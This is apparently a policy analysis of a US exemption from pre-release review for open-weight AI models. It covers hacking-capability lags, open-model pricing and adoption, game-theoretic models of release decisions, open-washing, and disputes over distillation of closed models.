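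Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level of hacking ability in November, about five months after Mythos 5 did in June. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's general index. If the same holds for hacking, an American open model would reach Mythos 5's level about eight months after June, in February 2027. A second estimate uses Ergo's general lag of nearly six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking was about three months longer than its general lag, and adding three months to Ergo's general lag gives about nine months, or March 2027.

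Either date could easily be wrong by several months. Both are based on a handful of models, and the gap has tended to close in jumps, so a single strong release from Meta, Nvidia or Amazon could bring the dates forward. A higher threshold would push them back. If officials set the threshold at the level of the best closed models of December 2026, open models would reach it in August or September 2027, assuming the same lags.

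Open models might never cross a threshold that moved with the frontier. If officials compared each new model with the leading model from six months earlier, an American open model eight or nine months behind in hacking would stay below the threshold, and its developer would never need the exemption.

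## Check whether customers move, and why

An open model takes business from a closed lab only if customers use it for work they would otherwise have paid the lab to do. It can match the lab's model on a test without this happening. Even if they switch, the challenger may earn little, because customers can run the weights themselves or pay another company to host them. In 2026 open models' share of usage rose quickly, but most of the money still went to the incumbents.

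### How hosts push prices down

Many hosts can sell the same open-weight model if its licence allows it. Suppose processing a million tokens costs $1 and a host charges $2. Another host can offer the same model for $1.80, and a third for $1.60. Hosts also compete on speed and reliability, but none of them has a better version of the model, so the price should fall until it barely covers the cost of computing. A closed model has no such rival sellers, so only competing models hold its price down.

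OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of companies that hosted models for customers of OpenRouter, a platform through which developers can use many companies' models, rose from 78 to 131 over the study period. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud and found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence.

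Competition doesn't push every price down to cost, though. Demirer and colleagues also found that prices continued to differ among models of similar intelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, so direct costs took only about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue. DeepSeek may run its models more cheaply than other hosts can, which would let it match their prices and still make a good margin.

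A developer can also use its licence to claim part of a host's revenue. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from services based on Kimi K3. A host with computing costs of $1 would then have to charge at least

$1 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ $1.43

The talks were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether the cloud companies accepted.

### One open and one closed model on the same job

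OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first among closed models by tokens processed. Its list price in October was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice what Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to send 1,000 requests of 86,200 tokens each, the average size for agents on OpenRouter in October. About 99% of those tokens are input, because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. Sellers usually discount input they have recently processed and stored. On OpenRouter, this input is about eight times cheaper on average. The last column below assumes that 90% of the input qualifies and that every seller gives the same discount.

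| Model | Cost without stored input | Cost with 90% of input stored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $359 | $90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $179 | $45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $179 | $45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open, August price) | $13 | $3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 but no less than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A host may charge less for it than Moonshot does. The models may also need different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a company would have to run its own work through each to know the real difference in cost.

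The price gap between the leading open and closed models is much smaller than the average gap. According to Mozilla's comparison, the best open model in September cost 60% as much as the closed leader. But American companies paid an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Much of the saving probably comes from choosing a smaller model, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, and less from its being open.

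### Usage has moved further than money

Most figures on adoption come from companies with a stake in the market. OpenRouter earns money from the usage it reports. Databricks, which publishes the index described in Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026), sells data and AI software to large companies. Menlo Ventures, which published *2026* (2026), has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Its report draws on a September survey of 400 American decision-makers who together oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Ramp, which issues corporate cards, tracks what its business customers pay for.

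| Figures from | Position of open models | What the figures omit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% of tokens in early December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 | Purchases directly from a lab or cloud, and models that companies run themselves |
| Databricks | 7.3% of enterprise tokens in July 2026, 30.9% in November | Companies that do not use Databricks, and how much anyone spent |
| Menlo Ventures | 11% of enterprise tokens in September 2025, 19% a year later; share of spending down from 6% to 4% | Probably many models hidden inside products that companies buy |
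| Ramp | 4.5% of AI-buying businesses paid a platform that serves such models in January 2026, 6.1% in July | Companies that run open models on their own or rented servers |

OpenRouter's 78% is much higher than Menlo's 19%, probably because developers go to OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, while a company that has settled on Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Menlo's figure is likely closer to the figure for the whole business market, even though the firm has an interest in Anthropic's success.

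A few models account for much of the traffic on OpenRouter, but developers can leave an open model as easily as they move to it. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28% fewer than the week before. Usage of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65% in the same week.

A rising share for open models doesn't show that customers left closed models, either. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Closed models' share fell from 69% to 22%, but their usage rose from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion. Open models' usage rose from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion, and some of that increase must be work that customers would not have paid a closed lab to do.

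Spending on OpenRouter has shifted much less. Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of it, which means that an average closed token costs roughly ten times as much as an open one. In Menlo's survey, the two average prices are enough to explain why open models have 19% of usage but so little of the money:

(0.19 × $0.13) / (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) ≈ 4%

Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% cut in token prices raises usage by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, so total spending hardly changes. If the estimate, which they call preliminary, is right, a challenger that cuts its prices gains users but very little income.

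Downloads are weaker evidence than any of these figures. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, presumably Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or try it for an afternoon and delete it. The 41% is also a share of open-model downloads only, so it doesn't compare open models with closed ones.

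The American developers covered by the exemption account for a small part of this usage. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was free, ranked ninth on OpenRouter in early December with 4.6 trillion tokens a week. Amazon's Ergo processed 2.5 trillion in its first week, about 1% of the platform's weekly total in late November. Over the whole year, seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of open-weight usage there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

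### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which gives the most detailed account of individual companies. They had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from three American companies.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

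DoorDash used 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

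Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so spending figures can miss this kind of use almost completely. The three companies show that large American businesses rely on open models for real work, but not how common this is. The chairs call the companies illustrative and picked them for an investigation into dependence on China.

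The chairs found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. The best American open model was tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones, though that was before Amazon released Ergo. An exemption from testing does little to lower prices, and improves performance only if it leads more developers to publish better models.

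According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" to record which models are inside a product, and limits on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The initiative would address the shortage directly. The limits would push some buyers towards American models, which could be open or closed.

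### The incumbents kept growing

The incumbents' revenue grew very fast, whereas it should have suffered if open models were taking their existing business. Menlo estimates that companies were spending on AI at an annual rate of $177 billion in September, and that 69% of this went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A year earlier, the three received 50% of $33 billion. Their combined revenue from companies therefore rose from about $16 billion to $123 billion, while everyone else's rose from about $16 billion to $54 billion.

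Google, one of this group, lost the most share. Its part of companies' API spending fell from 21% to 9%, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, but Ramp's payment data also put Anthropic and OpenAI far ahead. In August Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

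Growth in companies' token spending slowed in the autumn. In October, spending rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). A month later, Kharazian's *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026) reported that spending had risen 0.6% overall, with Anthropic up and OpenAI down. The average price of a token had fallen 21% in the month before the November post, and open models may well have contributed. But Kharazian also points to weak demand outside technical work and to SpaceXAI, whose share of business customers rose 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. The slowdown is too recent, and has too many possible causes, to count as a victory for open-weight challengers.

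### Who gets the money when an open model wins

Suppose a company uses a trillion tokens a year and moves all of that work from a closed model to an open one at Menlo's average prices. Its bill falls from $700,000 to $130,000. If it buys from a host that pays the developer 30%, as Moonshot proposed for K3, then

- the incumbent loses $700,000 in revenue;
- the customer saves $570,000;
- the host keeps $91,000, from which it must pay for its computers;
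- the developer receives $39,000.

The developer gains less than 6% of what the incumbent loses. It would receive the full $130,000 if the customer used the developer's own API, and nothing if the customer ran the weights itself, as Airbnb does. An exemption could take a good deal of business from the incumbents and still do little to fund the challengers' next models.

The Chinese developers' finances are consistent with this. DeepSeek had 46% of open-weight usage on OpenRouter over the year, but its total revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was $70.7 million. Anthropic made about that much revenue every nine hours in the third quarter. DeepSeek also made a net loss. Z.ai had revenue of $107 million in 2025 and lost $694 million (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*).

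Application companies often do better because they can keep their prices the same while paying less for the model inside their product. Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, used to adapt closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but has now built its own on Kimi K3. Platforms that only forward requests have a harder time. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that cheap tokens cut OpenRouter's income per token by about 60%, though its total revenue kept rising.

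Open-weight developers are trying to claim a larger share of the revenue their models generate. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If these terms spread, developers will earn more from each customer, but open models will lose some of the price advantage that attracted those customers.

### The reasons customers give

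People mention price most often, and usually add that a cheaper model is good enough. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told Chan and O'Brien that more than 90% of people do not need Mythos or Fable. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Thomson Reuters has moved document review from Claude to a model it built on Qwen, which is as clear a case as any of an incumbent losing work to an open model.

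Companies also want control over their data. A company that runs a model on its own servers need not worry that the developer will use its data to train a competing product. Others want to adapt the model to their own field by training it further, but only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey did this, up from 6% a year earlier. Of those, 91% relied on outside partners.

Some customers want to depend less on the top labs. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so open models give these customers some protection against losing access. Of the reasons customers give, this comes closest to regulation. None of the customers named here says it chose an open model because closed ones face a government review, or because open ones do not.

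These reasons also suggest that a short review would move few customers. A 30-day delay matters most to companies that want the best model as soon as it is available, but those moving to open models mostly say they can manage with a less capable one. Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses bought from Anthropic in the summer. Kharazian concluded that most businesses would not pay extra for the top model when a cheaper one was good enough.

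The two groups overlap somewhat. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, switched to K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch and called it "snappier" than Fable. The overlap should grow as open models improve. But a company that has built a model into a larger system, as DoorDash has, probably wouldn't spend months replacing it to avoid a 30-day wait. If a company can move work immediately, it might use an open model during the wait and switch back afterwards.

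A late release could still do a lab lasting harm. An earlier study of OpenRouter's data, *State of AI* (2026), found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than those who came later. If customers tend to stay with whichever model first handles their work, a closed lab delayed by a review could lose some of them permanently. This would help an open-weight challenger only if its model could already do the same work.

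### No sign of a shift in June

The nineteen days in June when Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were unavailable come closest to a natural test. If losing access drives customers to open-weight models, some Anthropic customers should have switched then. Figures from OpenRouter, Ramp and Menlo, and customers' comments to reporters, contain no direct evidence that they did.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison platform Arena, said that "restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". Z.ai had such an opening when it released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Anthropic's two models were offline. But Angelopoulos gave no figures on how many customers switched.

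American companies had begun to move much earlier. Quartz (2026) reported in early July that they had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. Figures for the following weeks are higher but inconsistent. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, while Fortune (2026) calls 58% in mid-July a record. Even if the share did jump at about that time, GLM-5.2 and falling prices could explain it as well as the withdrawal could.

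Anthropic did not lose customers overall. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, the largest gain of any AI company that month. A business counts as a customer however little it pays, so some may have moved part of their work elsewhere without changing this figure. OpenRouter could find out by checking what the accounts that used Fable before 12 June used while it was unavailable, and whether they returned to it in July.

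## Predict how developers change what they release

A developer can avoid the American review by publishing its weights, so the exemption may lead some developers to open models they would otherwise have kept closed. These developers may not be struggling challengers. A leading lab could publish a weaker model while keeping its best one closed, and a cloud company that would have published anyway gets the same relief as a start-up. Two game-theoretic studies examine when a developer benefits from opening a model. Neither is about pre-release review, but they give some idea of which developers an exemption could influence.

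### When opening a model pays

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts the model to a special field, such as law. Before either firm moves, a regulator announces an openness threshold θ, between 0 and 1, and a penalty p. If the model is less open than θ, the developer pays p, which can stand for any regulatory cost that open models escape. The firms then move in this order:

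1. They bargain over δ, the share of revenue that the developer gets from a closed model.
2. The developer, whose model starts at performance α₀, chooses its openness ω. A value near 0 means closed, and 1 means that everything is public and anyone may use it for anything.
3. The adapting firm pays to raise the model's performance to α₁, which also sets the revenue.

The developer's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

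where p applies only if ω is below θ. As the model becomes more open, the developer collects less of its share δ and relies more on ε, an indirect gain such as reputation. It also pays more to document and release the model (α₀ω) but less to run it for customers, because users run it themselves.

The solution works backwards from the last move. The adapting firm does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

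so it improves an open model but leaves a fully closed one as it is. Knowing this, the developer picks the openness with the highest payoff. It never stops just short of the threshold, because a tiny bit more openness would save it the whole penalty.

Suppose one unit of performance brings in $1 billion, the developer's share stays at one half, running costs are 5% of revenue and the threshold is 0.6. A weak model starts with revenue of $100 million and a flagship with $1 billion. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars, before any penalty.

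| Developer's model | Stay closed | Just meet the threshold | Open fully | Choice if the penalty is $10 million | Choice if it is $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, indirect gain of 10% | 45 | 19 | −43 | Stay closed and pay | Just meet the threshold |
| Weak, indirect gain of 50% | 45 | 99 | 188 | Open fully | Open fully |
| Flagship, indirect gain of 10% | 450 | −305 | −853 | Stay closed and pay | Stay closed and pay |

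The penalty changes only one developer's decision, and only once it exceeds about $26 million. The developer with a large indirect gain, perhaps a company that sells chips or cloud services, would open its model even without a rule. The flagship's developer would pay the penalty rather than open its model, and if the penalty were above $450 million, it would withdraw the model.

The result for the flagship depends heavily on the assumption that the cost of releasing a model openly rises in proportion to its performance. Without that cost, a penalty above about $155 million would be enough to make the developer meet the threshold. (Qiu and colleagues also give a general formula for the switching point, but it treats final performance as the same whether or not the model is open. In one of their own examples it puts the switch at about $195 million in these units, yet the developer opens its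 model at a penalty of $50 million. The table therefore compares payoffs directly.)

In that example, the model is weak and the two firms bargain again once the rule is in place. The developer's share rises from 53% to 97%, yet both firms gain. The developer's payoff grows from $47.8 million to $57.5 million, and the adapting firm's from $48 million to $109 million. For strong models, Qiu and colleagues find that a rule can at most move money from the developer to the adapting firm. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty instead of making its model more open.

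The American exemption is therefore unlikely to make developers open their models. The review applies only to state-of-the-art models, whose developers would rather bear the cost of review than open them. Even at the top of the earlier estimate, a 30-day delay costs Anthropic about $1.1 billion, which is small for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The European exemption does apply to weaker models, whose developers might respond, but it mostly saves them paperwork.

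### Keeping a customer when a rival arrives

Qiu and colleagues' game has no competing developer, but the two-period game in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one. In the first period, an incumbent sets a high or low fee for its model and decides how open to make it. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding tool, builds a product on the model. In the second, an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

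The more people use the product, the more the deployer learns about adapting the incumbent's model, which makes staying cheaper. Xu and colleagues call this the data flywheel and write its strength as k. But whatever the incumbent has published also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt. In the second period both developers choose full openness and the low fee, so the deployer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

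where Q₁ is first-period use and η₁ is the incumbent's openness in that period.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. It can "harvest" by charging the high fee, opening fully and accepting that the customer will leave later. It can "defend" by charging the high fee but restricting openness enough to keep the customer. Or it can "dominate" by charging the low fee, so that heavy use builds enough experience to keep the customer even with a fairly open model.

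In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. Their formulas then give these results:

| Flywheel strength k | Best strategy | First fee | First-period openness | Use in period 1 | Use in period 2 | Supplier in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 7.6 | Incumbent |
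| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Incumbent |
| 0.26, with full openness required | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant |

The last two rows show what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. If a law requires full openness, the incumbent cannot keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee. First-period use drops from 5.4 to 3.1, although the model is slightly more open. Welfare, the sum of all the firms' profits and the users' benefit, falls by about 13 in the first period and rises by about 8 in the second.

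In this illustration, the trap appears only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to about 0.267, where the analysis stops. Xu and colleagues add that the trap can disappear if the deployer can carry part of its experience over to the entrant's model. Many companies probably can do this. DoorDash, for example, told Congress that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

An incumbent can decline an exemption, unlike a requirement. Suppose an incumbent can avoid a fixed review cost only by opening its model fully. In the same illustration, a defending incumbent would do so once the review cost exceeded about 3% of its profit, and a dominating incumbent once it exceeded about 18%. The entrant then wins the customer in the second period. An exemption could therefore help challengers by giving an incumbent a reason to open its model, even if the challengers' own models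 never needed a review.

### Why a review is different

In practice, an incumbent that opened its model could seldom charge a high fee for it, because other hosts can undercut the fee once the weights are public under a permissive licence. Xu and colleagues assume that one company controls both a model's openness and the fee for using it, as Alibaba does when it sells access to Qwen on its own cloud. An incumbent would therefore earn less from opening its model than it does in their game, so only a more expensive review would persuade it to open.

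Neither game includes delay, the main burden of a review. Qiu and colleagues treat the penalty as a fixed sum, but a month's delay loses more revenue for a model that sells more. This makes little difference to the flagship in the numerical case, where staying closed would still be far better than opening even if a review cost its developer a tenth of the $450 million payoff. Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable, but a closed model under review is usually months ahead of any open one.

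Xu and colleagues note that giving a regulator confidential access to a model need not help an entrant the way a public release does. A government review therefore would not cause the openness trap by itself.

Both games also assume that everyone knows the rule and that it will last. The American framework is unpublished, and officials may already have narrowed the exemption. A developer that published its weights to avoid one 30-day review could never take them back, even if the government ended the exemption before its next release. A cautious developer would want a much larger benefit before publishing, so the games probably overstate how many would open their models.

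### Claiming the exemption without giving much away

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways companies might avoid duties under the EU's AI Act without breaking it. It calls conduct "avoision" when it complies with the letter of a law, defeats the law's purpose and saves the company money. Most of the paper's examples are hypothetical because companies had barely begun to respond to the Act, so it supports the list with cases from other fields. Chrysler, for instance, imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid one tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under environmental rules.

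One example from Yew and colleagues is open-washing, in which a developer calls a model open but withholds much of what would make it useful to others. The developer might keep back documentation, require users to sign up or attach a restrictive licence. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a developer could publish a model that is too expensive for most people to run. Whether most people can afford to run a model is a doubtful test, since customers can rent Kimi K3.1 Pro from a host even though it is far too large for an ordinary computer.

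How much developers gain from open-washing depends on how the law defines "open". The Commission's 2025 guidelines made open-washing harder in Europe by ruling out several kinds of restrictive licence. The American exemption reportedly requires only open weights. The European Open Source AI Index uses a much longer list of criteria, including whether a datasheet describes the training data and whether approved licences cover both the data and the training code. Lawmakers could adopt some of these criteria, but each extra one would also disqualify some challengers.

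A lab can also release a weaker open model alongside a closed flagship. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger version nearly matched o4-mini, a smaller closed model. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than the closed o3. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the frontier.

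The American exemption applies to each model separately, so this is hardly an abuse of it. Publishing gpt-oss would not have exempted GPT-5 from review, and gpt-oss would have been too weak to need review. A lab might still gain goodwill among developers, and officials who want to support open models might be more receptive to the lab.

Yew and colleagues' most serious charge is that the open-source exemption may be "a sort of subsidy for anti-competitive behavior". A large company can give away a model to stop a rival from earning money with a similar one, a practice sometimes called "AI dumping". It can also draw outside developers to its own technology and use what they build. Xu and colleagues report that Hugging Face counts more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

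Amazon and Nvidia can do this because they can earn back the cost of a free model through cloud services and chips, while a start-up that sells only its models cannot. But free models also save customers a lot of money, and they take business from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as from start-ups. The charge is convincing only if the large company later raises prices or closes its models after the competitors have gone, and Yew and colleagues don't show that any AI developer has done so. The exemption would also have to influence the decision to publish a model, and avoiding a month's wait is probably a minor reason for a company that gains this much from open models.

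### What developers have done so far

Qiu and colleagues compare their predictions with 15 existing models and find that models with higher scores generally keep more of their components closed, from 0% for the research model Pythia to 92% for Google's Gemini. This evidence is weak because the measure rates Llama 3 as almost as closed as GPT-4, at 80% against 82%, although the public can download Llama 3 but not GPT-4. Their separate comparison of open and closed models over time also counts Google's Gemma 2 as closed, although its weights are public.

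Meta's recent decisions fit the prediction better. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". A year later the company was delaying its largest open model and citing "novel safety concerns". It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. In October it published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

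Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentioned in early April, before the June order and the American exemption, that Meta apparently planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its next models. The October release therefore may not have been a response to the exemption, even though it came two months after companies learned of it.

Alibaba has gone from releasing an open-weight model to a closed one and back. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of how well models detect misused citations, lists Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-Plus as closed and the earlier Qwen-3.5 as open-weight. The closed model scored 79.97 on one measure and the open one 79.53, so Alibaba may have kept a model closed that was little better than its open one. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) lists a later model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, as open-weight, and it did about as well as the best closed models on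 one part of a cybersecurity test. This doesn't fit the idea that a developer opens only its weaker models.

The American framework does not cover Alibaba, so Alibaba's changes in release policy must have other causes. Competition is probably one of them. According to Epoch AI, Baidu, another Chinese company, gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

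OpenAI is the best test of whether a review pushes an incumbent towards openness, because it has been through one. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to be cleared through a government access process. The company learned of the exemption a few weeks later. From September it launched several GPT-6 models, which its release list shows in ChatGPT and its API, as before. OpenAI seems to have accepted the burden of review, as Qiu and colleagues' game predicts for a flagship model, but four months is a short time to change a business model.

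Nvidia's open releases match the middle row of the numerical case, and Nvidia was publishing models long before the exemption. None of these five companies has clearly changed a release because of the exemption.

### The dispute over distillation

A review that delays the leading labs' closed models also delays challengers that train on those models' outputs, so the more challengers rely on those models, the less the delay helps them.

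Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic complains that these competitors broke its terms of service and got around its regional restrictions. It does not object to distillation itself, which labs often use to make smaller versions of their own models.

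In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It says distillation greatly shortens the time they need to develop a model. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

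Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a think tank that favours a stronger American response. MiniMax reportedly redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If so, a later release would have delayed at least that part of MiniMax's work.

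The same figures weaken the claim that distillation explains everything, because DeepSeek accounts for only about 0.3% of the exchanges but develops some of the best open-weight models. The counts are minimums from one American company and cover different periods, so they may miss much of what DeepSeek did. SCSP acknowledges that a narrowing gap does not prove that distillation caused the narrowing, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

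Distillation can work very well on a narrow task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), training a small Llama model on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3%. The worked solutions helped much less on a harder set, where the best score was 16%, against 11% from questions and answers alone. The experiment is also a poor guide to what Moonshot can gain, because the model was small and had almost no ability at the start.

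Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a lab match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If a challenger had a tenth of an incumbent's computing power and distillation made it three times as efficient, it would still be at a disadvantage of more than three to one. The estimate is tentative, but its reasoning is sound. Labs still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and they cannot distil from a model that an incumbent keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers. The trusted-partner stage of a review could restrict access in this way.

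Another explanation is that Chinese labs learn mostly from each other. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports hearing that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other companies then close the remaining gap with further training. This is hearsay, but it fits how open releases spread. A delay to Claude would matter less to a lab building on DeepSeek.

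American developers learn from Chinese models too. Nvidia distilled one of its open models from a version of DeepSeek's R1, using 30 million examples, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method for detecting such influence and finds traces of R1 in all twelve later models it examines, including another from Nvidia. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that OpenAI's gpt-oss may show some influence from a family of reasoning models that includes R1.

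Training on an open model's outputs may be the only legal way for an American challenger to learn from a very strong model. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. The terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way. Sequoia invests in technology companies and may want looser terms, but it describes the difference accurately.

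A delay to a closed model may therefore slow American challengers only by slowing the Chinese developers they learn from, and by less. Suppose a 30-day review delays Chinese developers by 15 days, and half of that delay passes on to the American developers who learn from them. The American firms would lose about a week and gain about three weeks on the incumbent. Both the 15 days and the half are guesses. If American challengers learned directly from each new closed model, the review would delay them more, and they would gain less on the incumbent.

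## Weigh the competitive gain against the safety cost

If the exemption did no harm, even a small gain in competition would justify it. Its critics think it does harm, because an American developer may publish weights that the government has not tested and nobody can take back. Its defenders reply that open models have security benefits, and that testing them would mainly protect the incumbents. Most of the people and companies making these arguments have money at stake, which is a reason to check the arguments but does not make them wrong.

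### Anthropic wants the same test for open and closed models

In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks open models may be more dangerous than closed ones, but wants to use tests to find out.

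Amodei opposes banning open models and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also opposes barring American companies from using Chinese models, since legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse them. Such a ban would protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors, so his opposition is some evidence that he isn't simply seeking protection. But he also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would slow Anthropic's rivals. Testing open models would help Anthropic too, because delaying their release would give it more time before it had to compete with them.

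China is the main difficulty for Amodei's proposal. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI. Until China agrees to take part, a mandatory American test would delay American open models but not the stronger Chinese ones.

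### More than 200 companies oppose early restrictions

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the opposing case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, which began with 25 signatories. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, and that SpaceX had signed by the following Tuesday. Amazon joined later, and the list grew to more than 200. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

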